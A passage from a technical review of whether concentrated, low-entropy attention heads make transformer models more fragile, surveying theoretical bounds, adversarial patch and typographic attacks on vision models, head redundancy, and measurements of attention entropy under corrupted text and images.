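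One definition of a layer's sensitivity is the largest distance between its original attention map and any map that an attacker can produce. According to a theorem based on this definition, sensitivity falls as the layer's minimum attainable entropy rises. The proof uses the set of all maps whose entropy is at or above the minimum. Raising the minimum only removes maps from this set, so the greatest distance between two of its members cannot increase. When the minimum reaches the entropy of uniform attention, only the uniform map is left, so the attention weights cannot change.

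If the attention entropy over two tokens is at least 0.325, neither weight can exceed 0.9. An attack could then move the weights at most from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 1.13. Raising the minimum entropy to 0.673 lowers the largest possible weight to 0.6 and the largest possible distance to 0.28.

The proof shows that the upper limit on the map's sensitivity falls as the minimum rises, but the sensitivity of a particular map could be well below that limit. The proof also does not account for the size of the input change, so it does not show whether a small edit would be enough to move the map as far as the limit allows.

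The theorem and Yudin and colleagues' bound are therefore compatible. In the two-token example with β = 10 and m = 1, the slope is almost zero, as the bound describes, but an edit that reverses the gap moves nearly all the weight, as the theorem describes. The two results also refer to different entropies. The slope depends on the current row, whereas the theorem depends on the lowest entropy the layer could reach on any input. Kim and colleagues' uniform row has the maximum entropy, yet a slight change to the input can make it much more concentrated because the layer's minimum entropy is low.

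Mehrpanah and colleagues tested their prediction on vision transformers (ViT-B/16) trained from scratch on a small subset of ImageNet at a range of learning rates. For each of 500 images per model, they searched for the small input change that moved the attention map furthest, after scaling the maps from before and after the change to length 1. Higher learning rates gave lower entropy, and maps further from uniform attention were more sensitive.

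However, attention in all of these layers was rather diffuse. Average entropy ranged from about 5.3, which is practically uniform, down to about 4.0, which corresponds to 55 effective patches. In this range, Yudin and colleagues' bound also tends to rise as entropy falls, from 0.005 for an even spread over 196 patches to 0.018 for an even spread over 55. The experiment thus covers only the diffuse side of the peak and provides little evidence about heads that put most of their weight on one token. Some individual heads could also have been much more concentrated than the averages suggest.

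A comparison of training methods on the same images gives a less uniform picture:

| Training method | Average entropy | Sensitivity of last layer's map | Sensitivity of map averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| On adversarial images | 5.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| With a penalty on input gradients | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| With a high learning rate | 5.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

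The two models with lower entropy had much more sensitive maps when the maps were averaged over all layers. In the last layer alone, the model with the high learning rate was no more sensitive than the ordinary one. The methods also change the weights in other ways, so entropy may not cause the differences.

A smaller transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, fits the theory less well. Across seven training methods, its average entropy was always within 0.0001 of the maximum, but the sensitivity of the last layer's map ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The entropy on unaltered images therefore did not determine how far an attack could move the map. The two models with the lowest entropy were among the least sensitive on this measure, but slightly more sensitive than the ordinary model when Mehrpanah and colleagues traced attention through all the layers.

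Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the link between entropy and sensitivity to the requirement that weights sum to one. When they removed this requirement and computed the weights with the GELU function, the trend reversed, and maps further from uniform became less sensitive. But the trend kept its original direction when they removed the requirement and used ReLU, ELU+1 or cosine similarity instead. Normalisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they acknowledge that removing it is not enough to reverse the trend.

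Their measure also tracks changes in the map, not in the model's answer. The search rewards changes in the map and slightly penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, so it may find images on which the attention moves a long way while the prediction stays the same. Such a shift is a serious fault in an explanation, but it is weaker evidence for Choi and colleagues' claim about unstable predictions.

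## What happens when the selected token itself changes

Along the value pathway, the attention weights stay fixed and the edit changes the values they multiply. If token j's value changes by Δvⱼ, the head's output changes by pⱼΔvⱼ. A head that gives a token 0.92 of its attention weight therefore passes on 92% of any change in that token's value, no matter how small the head's softmax Jacobian is.

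A small change to the selected token can affect the head's output far more through the token's value than through the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the two effects in the first six layers of several trained vision transformers. The median effect through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the effect through the values. The comparison used a single image, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

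### Average and worst-case changes

The table compares two heads that can each attend to ten tokens. One puts all its weight on a single token, and the other attends evenly to all ten. Each edit moves one token's value vector by a distance of 1, and the attention weights stay fixed.

| Change in the head's output | All weight on one token | Even attention |
|---|---|---|
| One random token changes: average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
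| One random token changes: largest | 1 | 0.1 |
| One random token changes: root mean square | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| All ten change in unrelated directions: root mean square | 1 | 0.32 |
| All ten change in the same direction | 1 | 1 |

The head that attends to one token changes by the full amount one time in ten and otherwise not at all, while the head that attends evenly always changes by a tenth. The average change is the same for both because the weights in any row sum to one. If a distribution shift moves every value in the same direction, attention entropy doesn't affect the result.

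Which head is safer also depends on how far the head's output can move before the model's answer changes. If that threshold is 0.5, a single random edit changes the answer one time in ten with the one-token head and never with the even head. If it is 0.05, the edit still changes the answer one time in ten with the one-token head, but every time with the even head. The one-token head can also be safer when many tokens change. If six of the ten tokens change in the same direction, the even head's output moves by 0.6 and always crosses the 0.5 threshold, whereas the one-token head's output crosses it six times in ten.

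The root mean square in the table comes from a general formula. If each of n tokens is equally likely to change by a length of δ, the expected squared change in the output is

δ²(p₁² + … + pₙ²) / n.

Rows A and B from the earlier comparison have the same entropy and the same 41 tokens, but they differ on this sum.

| Measure | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Yudin and colleagues' bound on how far the weights respond | 0.50 | 0.09 |
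| Sum of squared weights | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Largest output change when one value changes by 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Row A is more sensitive to a change in the logits, and row B is more sensitive to a change in a value. The two rows have the same entropy, so ranking them by entropy captures neither difference.

For the value route, entropy does set a minimum on the sum of squared weights. The logarithm is concave, so ln(Σpⱼ²) is at least Σpⱼ ln pⱼ, which is −H. The sum is therefore at least exp(−H), or 0.90 for a row with an entropy of 0.1. This bound is the best mathematical support for the fragility conjecture, but high entropy does not guarantee a small sum. A row that gives half its weight to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others has an entropy of 4.1, or 63 effective tokens, yet its sum of squares is still 0.25, sixteen times the minimum for that entropy.

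These calculations assume that every token is equally likely to change and that every change is the same size. Attention sinks break both assumptions. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the opening marker and 0.1 to one word. Its entropy is only 0.33, but editing the text doesn't change the marker, so the head passes on at most a tenth of a change in the word's value. If the sink is an ordinary, editable token, its small value vector usually limits the effect of an edit. Cunningham and Muça Cirone showed that the direction of a value matters too, so a large change may still have little effect on later layers.

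In deeper layers, the damage from an edited token may have spread to other tokens' positions. Garg and Beck tested this with activation patching, restoring clean activations at selected positions while the model processed damaged input. In a ten-layer model of number sequences, restoring a damaged position at layer 0 changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring the damaged positions had almost no effect, and the undamaged positions mattered more. The same shift occurred in pretrained language models, at a depth that varied with the task. A head in a late layer can therefore put all its attention weight on a correctly spelled word and still pick up the effects of a typo elsewhere.

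### Flipping a classifier with one token

Varre and colleagues tested reliance on one token in a task that did not require it. They divided a vocabulary into four groups, one per label, and built each input from ten random tokens from one group, plus a classification token that collects information from them. Any one of the ten tokens is enough to identify the label, so a model can classify perfectly whether it spreads its attention evenly, puts it all on one token, or does something in between.

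After training, the token that received the most attention from the classification token was swapped between two inputs with different labels. Nine of the ten tokens in each input still indicated its original label. A prediction counted as a flip if the model chose the other input's label instead.

In a model with one layer and one softmax head, the exchange easily reversed the prediction. Varre and colleagues attribute this to the concentrating effect of softmax training, which their theorem describes. They also ran the same test with five other attention functions, including sigmoid and linear attention, each with and without normalisation. Their theory predicts no such concentration for unnormalised sigmoid attention.

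This test is harsher than changing a value at random, because the incoming token is one the head already favours. Suppose tokens with the correct label have a value of +1 and those with the other label have a value of −1. The favoured token has a logit of 5 and the other nine have logits of 0, so the favoured token gets 0.94 of the weight. The output is +1.

| Replacement for the favoured token | Its weight | Head's output |
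|---|---|---|
| Other label's favoured token (logit 5) | 0.94 | −0.89 |
| Ordinary token of the other label (logit 0) | 0.10 | +0.80 |

In the second case, the new token's key matches the query less well, so most of the weight moves to the nine correct tokens. A concentrated head can therefore withstand the loss of its chosen token if the replacement receives little weight and the other tokens carry the same information. The experiment shows how a concentrated classifier responds to a well-chosen substitution, and an ordinary typo would probably do less damage.

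The effect gradually disappeared as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers. Each head still had sparse attention, but different heads concentrated on different tokens. The researchers always reported the flip rate for the most vulnerable head, so the decline did not come simply from averaging in less vulnerable heads.

### Tokens and patches that attract attention

An attacker who controls one token can give it a key that draws a head's attention, without needing to know which token the head already relies on. If the controlled token's attention weight rises from 0.01 to 0.9, its value contributes ninety times as much to the head's output. The key affects the attention row of every token that can attend to it, so a single change can redirect many rows at once.

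Lovisotto and colleagues demonstrated this on images in 2022. They placed a 16 × 16-pixel patch in the corner of a picture, covering exactly one of the model's tokens, and let an optimiser choose the pixels freely. Ordinary patch attacks follow the gradient of the model's error, which is so small through the attention weights that the attacks mostly exploit the values. Lovisotto and colleagues added a second objective to raise the logits between the image's queries and the patch's key. They used the logits because softmax flattens the gradient of the weights.

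The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The last column is for a version that targets only the query of the classification token.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch attracts all queries | Patch attracts classification query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
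| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

Attracting attention made the attack much stronger against ViT-B but helped much less against DeiT-B, a similar model with a different training method. The effect was clearest in DETR, an object-detection model. In one version, an ordinary adversarial patch reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 31.8, while a patch optimised only to attract attention in the first transformer layer reduced it to 2.1. The score left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was disrupting detection elsewhere in the image. With a smaller patch and another version of DETR, however, the ordinary attack reduced the score more than redirecting attention alone.

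To find out when such attacks work, Lovisotto and colleagues simulated a head with its queries in one cluster and its keys in another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the queries made it the best match for nearly all of them. A smaller move was enough when the query and key weights were larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the mean of the inputs was further from zero. In the first layer of ViT-B, training raised the spectral norm of the query-key product from 0.8 to 61.

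Low entropy on clean images is not one of these conditions. Large query and key weights make concentration possible, but a head with such weights can still attend broadly until a patch provides a matching key. The experiment also confirms that a small gradient is poor evidence of safety, because a patch with unrestricted pixels can close a wide margin even though the first small changes to its pixels barely affect the attention weights.

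Deformable transformers are more resistant to this attack. Each query attends to only a few keys, which are determined by the query's own features, so no key is available to all the queries. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that patches designed to attract every query are therefore ineffective, and instead uses several patches that work together. Attending to only a few keys limits each row's entropy, but these concentrated rows are harder to hijack because they concentrate in different places. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) similarly attacks robot-control models with patches that draw attention from the words relevant to the robot's action.

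An attack can also activate heads that are normally idle. A written word in a picture can mislead CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for example when someone puts the name of one object on a photograph of another. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) traced this weakness to a small group of heads in the second half of the model. In these heads, the classification token uses itself as an attention sink unless the picture contains text, in which case the heads carry the text's content to the classification token.

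Hufe and colleagues then set the weight on the sink by hand, and found that more weight weakened the attack and less weight strengthened it. Removing the heads' contributions to the classification token improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on ImageNet pictures with misleading text, and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary ones. This involved no more than about a tenth of the model's heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) extends the method to find such heads without labelled examples. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink has low entropy on ordinary pictures, but its vulnerability comes from what it attends to when text appears.

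### Redundancy between heads

A model adds the outputs of many heads, so its dependence on a token is determined by all the heads together. Suppose a layer has ten heads that copy the same kind of information from ten tokens, and one token's value changes by 1. The table shows the resulting change in the ten heads' average output.

| Where the heads attend | Entropy of each head | Entropy of the averaged row | Largest change |
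|---|---|---|---|
| All heads attend evenly | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| Each head attends to a different token | 0 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| All heads attend to the same token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The averaged row does not show how individual heads behave, but it is the better measure of how much the layer depends on one token. If ten heads each concentrate on a different token, the layer as a whole depends no more on any one token than it would with ten even heads.

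Heads do not always spread out like this. When Varre and colleagues trained small models to repeat a pair of tokens, computing the loss only on the final prediction, most heads duplicated one another.

Duplicate heads still protect a model against the loss of a head. A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduced the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. An experimenter who removed only one of these heads could easily conclude that the model barely depended on it.

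But several of the backup heads attend to the same name as the heads they replace, so a typo in "Mary" changes their input too. Redundancy between heads can therefore hide the effect of removing one head without protecting the model from a change to a token those heads all attend to.

Researchers disagree about how this compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become important once the main ones are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating components constantly oppose the main signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They gradually changed the signal in one or two key neurons, from its normal strength through zero to its opposite, while language models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these opposed the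 signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have shown no response at first and then begun to respond.

The distinction matters for edited text because edits often weaken or distort a head's signal without removing it. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a small loss should bring a little compensation, whereas a dormant backup might not respond until the loss was large. Their evidence for a proportional response is good within the range they tested, but they deliberately chose components whose connection to the answer was clear, so the proportions may not hold for the whole network.

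Compensation may also become weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models and compared the effects at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered the whole loss, but in the model with 12 billion, 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the correct name. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to reduce in compensation.

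Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them, by storing their weights at low precision. Damaging ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model reduced the direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. This kind of damage is closer to the effect of an edit than removal is, since the heads stay active and pass on a distorted signal. But the text was still intact, so the other heads had clean information to work with.

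### When many heads share a token

Attention sinks are the most common case of many heads selecting the same token. Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A model can often still work well after one of these heads is removed, but not after the token they share is removed.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that disabling a few dimensions of the vector at the main sink token reduced all four reported scores on an audio-visual benchmark to zero. Doing the same at a random token from a different set of sinks left the scores close to normal. In ordinary use, dependence on the main sink token is a problem mainly when someone leaves out an opening marker that always came first in training, as Barbero and colleagues found.

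Attention is easier to disturb when many heads rely on the same ordinary content. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found that attention in several image models settled on the same few patches across rows, heads and layers. Adding noise to a picture could change the set of favoured patches entirely. They suspected that distorting these shared patches could make the whole attention pattern fail.

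Their remedy included a training penalty on the similarity between each row and the average row. Ignoring a threshold that discards small weights, the penalty is 1 when all rows are the same, even if each row spreads its attention evenly. If each of 196 rows put all its weight on a different patch, the penalty would be only 0.07, although every row would have zero entropy. In one model, the penalty reduced the error score on corrupted images from 46.1 to 44.4 and barely changed accuracy on clean images, from 83.9% to 84.0%. This modest gain came from making rows differ from one another, which does not require higher entropy in any of them.

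## How heads respond to corrupted text and new domains

Chan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how individual heads respond to ordinary damage rather than a targeted attack. They took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and applied their six perturbations to each one. They compared the normalised entropy of each of GPT-2's 144 heads on the clean and damaged versions. A head's entropy change is its average normalised entropy on damaged text minus its average on clean text, so a positive change means its attention spread out.

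### Entropy change and head type

Chan and colleagues compared the entropy changes at 30% damage with four scores for each head. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction scores measure where a head attends. The copying score measures the head's output and doesn't involve queries, keys or attention weights. To compute it, they passed the vectors of 5,000 random tokens through the head's value and output matrices, converted each result into scores for the next token, and calculated the proportion of tokens that ranked in the top five of their own results.

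The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The second column gives the severity of the damage, measured as the normalised edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and damaged text.

| Damage at 30% | Change in continuations | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
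| Random characters | 0.88 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Typos | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 0.57 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Under every kind of damage, heads with high induction scores tended to rank near the top for entropy change, and heads with high previous-token scores near the bottom. These correlations only compare heads with one another, so a high rank can mean a large increase or just a small decrease.

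A plausible explanation for the shuffling result is that a head that always attends to the previous token can keep doing so when the tokens are out of order, so its entropy should hardly change. A head that attends to a particular word or a familiar sequence may instead spread its weight over several poor matches. Previous-token heads would then rank low because the other heads' entropy rose. This counts slightly against the fragility conjecture, since a head with a high previous-token score is necessarily concentrated.

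Random tokens and shuffling, the only perturbations that keep the number of tokens fixed, produce the two strongest correlations with both the previous-token and induction scores. With the other four, the clean and damaged averages can cover different sets of rows. This probably adds noise and may explain why character damage, which disrupted the continuations most, had the weakest correlation with the induction score and one of the weakest with the previous-token score.

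The correlations also vary considerably between layers, and Chan and colleagues state that they don't establish a causal role for any type of head.

### Whether damage concentrates or spreads attention

The direction of the change seems to depend on the damage. In May 2026, emilyzfliu, in *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, fitted a straight line to each GPT-2 head's entropy as the damage to WikiText-2 passages increased. The blog's author, Emily Liu, is also one of Chan's co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent. The slopes showed three patterns:

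- With random character substitution, entropy fell in more heads than it rose.
- With shuffled tokens, it mostly rose.
- With random token substitution, it rose in some heads and fell in others.

The post suggests that character noise breaks familiar words into unfamiliar fragments, and that some heads then attend mainly to the few positions that remain reliable, much as they do with attention sinks. Character noise certainly affects the first layers, where the cosine similarity between clean and damaged activations was at most about 0.7, compared with about 0.95 for light token substitution or shuffling. The 0.7 may exaggerate the damage, though, because the same position can hold different pieces of text in the two versions.

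Moving more of a head's weight to the sink would lower its entropy even if its attention to the real words kept the same proportions. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, and the remaining weights, rescaled to sum to 1, have an entropy of 2.6 nats. The entropy of the whole row is then 1.71 nats. If the first token's weight rises to 0.8 and the proportions among the other weights stay the same, the entropy falls to 1.02 nats. Neither GPT-2 study removed the first token before calculating entropy, so their results combine the effect of heads becoming less active with the effect of heads selecting fewer words.

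Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, reached a different conclusion about typos. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They used only definitions that the model answered correctly without typos, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition.

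They also tried to separate the typo from its effect on tokenisation. If "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", the split control text contains the correctly spelled "young" split into "y" and "oung". Their score uses one minus the normalised entropy of each row, so a concentrated head scores high. They subtracted the higher of the scores on clean text and split text from the score on text with typos.

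The average difference was slightly negative in all ten models, between −0.003 and −0.005. The largest negative differences were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that heads correct typos by spreading attention across the context instead of concentrating it on particular tokens.

But the method is biased towards negative differences. If typos had no effect and the three scores differed only by chance, the typo score would be the highest only a third of the time, so the difference would be negative twice as often as positive. A head could also get a large negative difference because splitting a correctly spelled word made its attention more concentrated. So the result is weak evidence that typos spread attention. It also doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, since adding one character to a definition is a much milder change than replacing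 a fixed share of the characters in a passage.

### Whether the heads that change matter

A large change in a head's entropy doesn't show that the head contributes to the model's errors. Chan and colleagues tested this with activation patching, restoring the clean output of one head at a time. They measured recovery as the percentage of the damage that this undid. These are the correlations between recovery and the four head scores for the two perturbations that keep the number of tokens fixed:

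| Score | Prediction error, random tokens | Prediction error, shuffling | Continuations, random tokens | Continuations, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Induction | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Copying | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The induction score had one of the strongest relationships with entropy change and almost none with recovery. The copying score showed the opposite pattern. So entropy change and the damage a head passes on seem to depend on different properties of the head. The copying score's relationship with recovery fits the role of the value pathway, since a head that copies the identity of the token it attends to will copy a wrong token as readily as a right one.

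Heads that copy well might also be concentrated in influential layers or have larger outputs, either of which would be a simpler explanation for the copying result. Chan and colleagues therefore averaged the repeated observations of each head and controlled for its layer and the size of its combined value and output matrices. The correlation between copying and recovered prediction error barely changed for random tokens, from 0.76 to 0.73, but fell from 0.64 to 0.51 for shuffling. For continuations, the correlations after these controls were 0.78 with random tokens and 0.44 with shuffling.

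These controls don't show that copying itself causes the recovery, and Chan and colleagues say that copying heads may have more influence in general. They estimated uncertainty by resampling heads, so their intervals don't cover variation between passages, random seeds or models. The head measurements come from one small model and one collection of text.

In the blog post, emilyzfliu tested the importance of heads by removing, one at a time, those with the steepest entropy slopes under each kind of damage. Under character noise, removing either L11H11 or L11H7, both in the last layer, brought the model's continuations noticeably closer to the clean ones. L11H11's attention had spread out, so emilyzfliu suggests that this head was collecting corrupted evidence from across the passage. Under shuffling, removing the selected heads mostly made the continuations worse, which suggests that these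 heads had been helping the model handle the shuffled text. Under token substitution, removing any of the selected heads had a negligible effect.

The opposite effects under character noise and shuffling are the most useful result, because they show a strong entropy response can accompany either harm or help. But the post counts any change of more than 0.15% as a real effect, tests only a few heads and doesn't compare them with heads whose entropy stayed the same. It therefore can't show whether entropy change identifies important heads better than random choice.

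In three Gemma 2 models, Tsuji and colleagues removed the 1.5% of heads whose attention concentration changed most with typos, and separately removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

| Model | Heads removed | Full model | Without the most changed heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
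| 9 billion parameters | 10 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| 27 billion parameters | 22 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.33 |

In the two larger models, removing random heads did more harm than removing the heads whose entropy changed most. The most changed heads also didn't seem to deal specifically with typos, since removing them reduced accuracy on clean text about as much as on text with typos, or more. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the 27-billion-parameter result may depend on which random heads they drew. Still, these experiments give no evidence that the heads with the largest entropy changes matter most.

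### A one-word change in a coherent text

Swapping one correctly spelled word for another can also shift attention. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Dutch language models on stories designed to cause a "coherence illusion", in which a misleading earlier word makes an incoherent text seem to make sense. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" is wrong, but the earlier mention of an apple makes the mistake easier to miss. In the control version, the fruit she doesn't eat is a green pear, so no apple appears before the last sentence.

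All ten models gave the final "apple" a higher probability when the earlier sentence mentioned an apple. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the researchers compared each head's entropy between the two versions as the model processed "again". The heads that differed most were mainly in the second half of the network. Setting the values of the top 25 to zero hardly changed the probability of "apple" in the control version, but changed it in the illusion version and in the two versions where Megan really had eaten an apple.

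Takmaz and colleagues take this to mean that the heads track how the story fits together. But the three affected versions are also the three that mention an apple before the last sentence, so the heads may make an earlier word more likely to recur. Removing the same heads had a similar effect in a second set of stories with "again", but it affected every version in a set with "too". Without a comparison with random heads, it is hard to tell how specific the effect is.

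Entropy helped find heads involved in the model's response to this edit. But the researchers selected them by the difference in entropy between two texts, so the result doesn't show whether the heads' attention was concentrated to begin with. They also warn that diffuse attention doesn't necessarily mean confusion, because a model may need to gather information from many places.

### The floor effect and other problems with entropy change

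None of these text studies tests whether a head's entropy on clean text predicts its sensitivity. They compare entropy change with head type, or select heads by entropy change and remove them. Testing Choi and colleagues' hypothesis would require ranking the heads by their entropy on clean text and checking whether those with low entropy react more when the text changes. Chan and colleagues' data would allow this, since they needed every head's entropy on clean text to calculate the change.

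Such a test shouldn't use entropy change to measure the reaction, because of a floor effect. Normalised entropy can't go below 0, so a head that starts at 0.02 can fall by at most 0.02 but rise by up to 0.98. If some damage left every head at 0.5, a head that started at 0.1 would rise by 0.4 and one that started at 0.9 would fall by 0.4. Anyone who looked only for increases would conclude that concentrated heads were more sensitive, although both heads changed by the same amount.

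The entropy floor may partly explain the induction result. Many induction heads attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, so they may start with low entropy on ordinary text and have more room to rise. But the floor can't explain the whole pattern, because previous-token heads also have concentrated attention and their correlations are negative.

Using the absolute size of the change doesn't solve the problem, because entropy changes faster when it is near zero. In a row with two tokens, reducing the top weight from 0.98 to 0.97 raises the entropy by 0.037 nats, while reducing it from 0.60 to 0.59 raises it by only 0.004. The same amount of weight moves in both cases, but the concentrated row appears nine times as sensitive.

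A large shift of attention can leave entropy unchanged. The table compares three changes to a row of attention weights over three tokens. The last column shows the share of attention that moved from one token to another, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.

| Change | Weights before | Weights after | Entropy change (nats) | Attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated head switches token | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0 | 0.97 |
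| Concentrated head loosens | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.53 | 0.18 |
| Diffuse head evens out | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.01 | 0.06 |

The head that switches to the wrong token has changed the most, but its entropy stays the same. We should expect this failure from a concentrated head when an edit overturns a wide margin, so entropy change could miss the cases that the fragility conjecture is about. The head that loosens has the largest entropy change even though it still gives 80% of its weight to the original token.

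Comparing the weights directly avoids these problems, but the tokens in the two rows must correspond. Matching them is easy after token substitution, shuffling and most damage to images, but much harder after typos.

### Image corruption

Blur and noise leave every patch of an image in place, so a vision transformer's attention weights can be compared directly between the clean and corrupted versions. Interest in attention concentration and robustness in these models goes back to Guo and colleagues, whose training penalty was meant to reduce "token overfocusing", their term for reliance on a few shared patches.

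Their term covers two properties. Each row may be concentrated on a few patches, and different rows may favour the same patches. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured the two separately in small vision transformers trained on 100 classes of photographs. Three models learned to reproduce the attention maps of a previously trained "teacher" model, three started from the teacher's weights, and three started from scratch.

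In the table, row similarity is the measure Guo and colleagues used, and stability is the cosine similarity between attention maps for clean and corrupted images.

| Training method | Average entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens | Row similarity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's attention | 3.61 | 37 | 0.468 | 0.810 |
| Started from the teacher's weights | 4.14 | 63 | 0.513 | 0.742 |
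| Started from scratch | 4.34 | 77 | 0.584 | 0.750 |

The models with the most concentrated attention also had the most stable attention, the opposite of what the fragility conjecture predicts. This held even though cosine similarity tends to favour diffuse attention. Two nearly even maps have a cosine close to 1 whatever the images show, while two rows concentrated on different patches have a cosine close to 0.

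Concentration may not explain this advantage, however. The queries and keys of these models were also more stable under corruption, so at least part of the advantage arose before the softmax. The models' attention rows were also the least alike, so the comparison can't separate the effect of concentration from that of row similarity. This group averaged 37 effective tokens, which is far from the extreme concentration found in many language-model heads. The figures are averages over whole models, so they don't show whether the more concentrated heads within a model were more stable.

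Stable attention did not make these models more accurate on corrupted images either. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of images corrupted by effects such as noise and blur, the fully trained models that copied the teacher's attention kept about 71% of their clean accuracy. One model that started from the teacher's weights kept 75%, and one trained from scratch kept 72%. Ponnock cautions that the last two figures come from single runs.

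An average over a whole network may also hide opposite changes in different layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared attention entropy on clean and corrupted images in each layer of ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer. For both blur and noise, the difference had one sign in the early layers and the opposite sign in the later ones. They first describe this as attention becoming more concentrated in the early layers and more diffuse in the later ones, but elsewhere they interpret the sign the other way round. It is therefore clearer that the early and later layers changed in opposite directions than which of them became more diffuse. They also averaged over all the heads in each layer, so the pattern could come from only a few heads.

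### Unfamiliar images and text

Ponnock also tested the models on uncorrupted but unfamiliar images, including drawings, sculptures, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The three models that copied the teacher's attention stopped training after 145, 220 and 290 passes through the data. They kept 44%, 46% and 48% of their ordinary accuracy on these images, although their average entropies differed by only about 0.01. When Ponnock trained all three for the full 300 passes, each kept about 49%, almost the same as the models that had started from the teacher's weights. Robustness improved while entropy stayed almost constant, so something other than the average concentration of attention must have produced the improvement.

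For text, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained versions of GPT-2 in which some heads used softmax and others used a sigmoid. Each layer had 12 heads, and the number of sigmoid heads was 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12. The training text was OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The researchers then measured perplexity on 15 other kinds of text without any further training. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

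| Softmax and sigmoid heads per layer | OpenWebText | Tweets | Computer code | PubMed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 21.3 | 133.7 | 14.4 | 64.3 | 105.0 |
| 6 and 6 | 21.4 | 140.1 | 13.8 | 60.5 | 99.5 |
| 0 and 12 | 21.8 | 152.9 | 11.7 | 47.2 | 76.9 |

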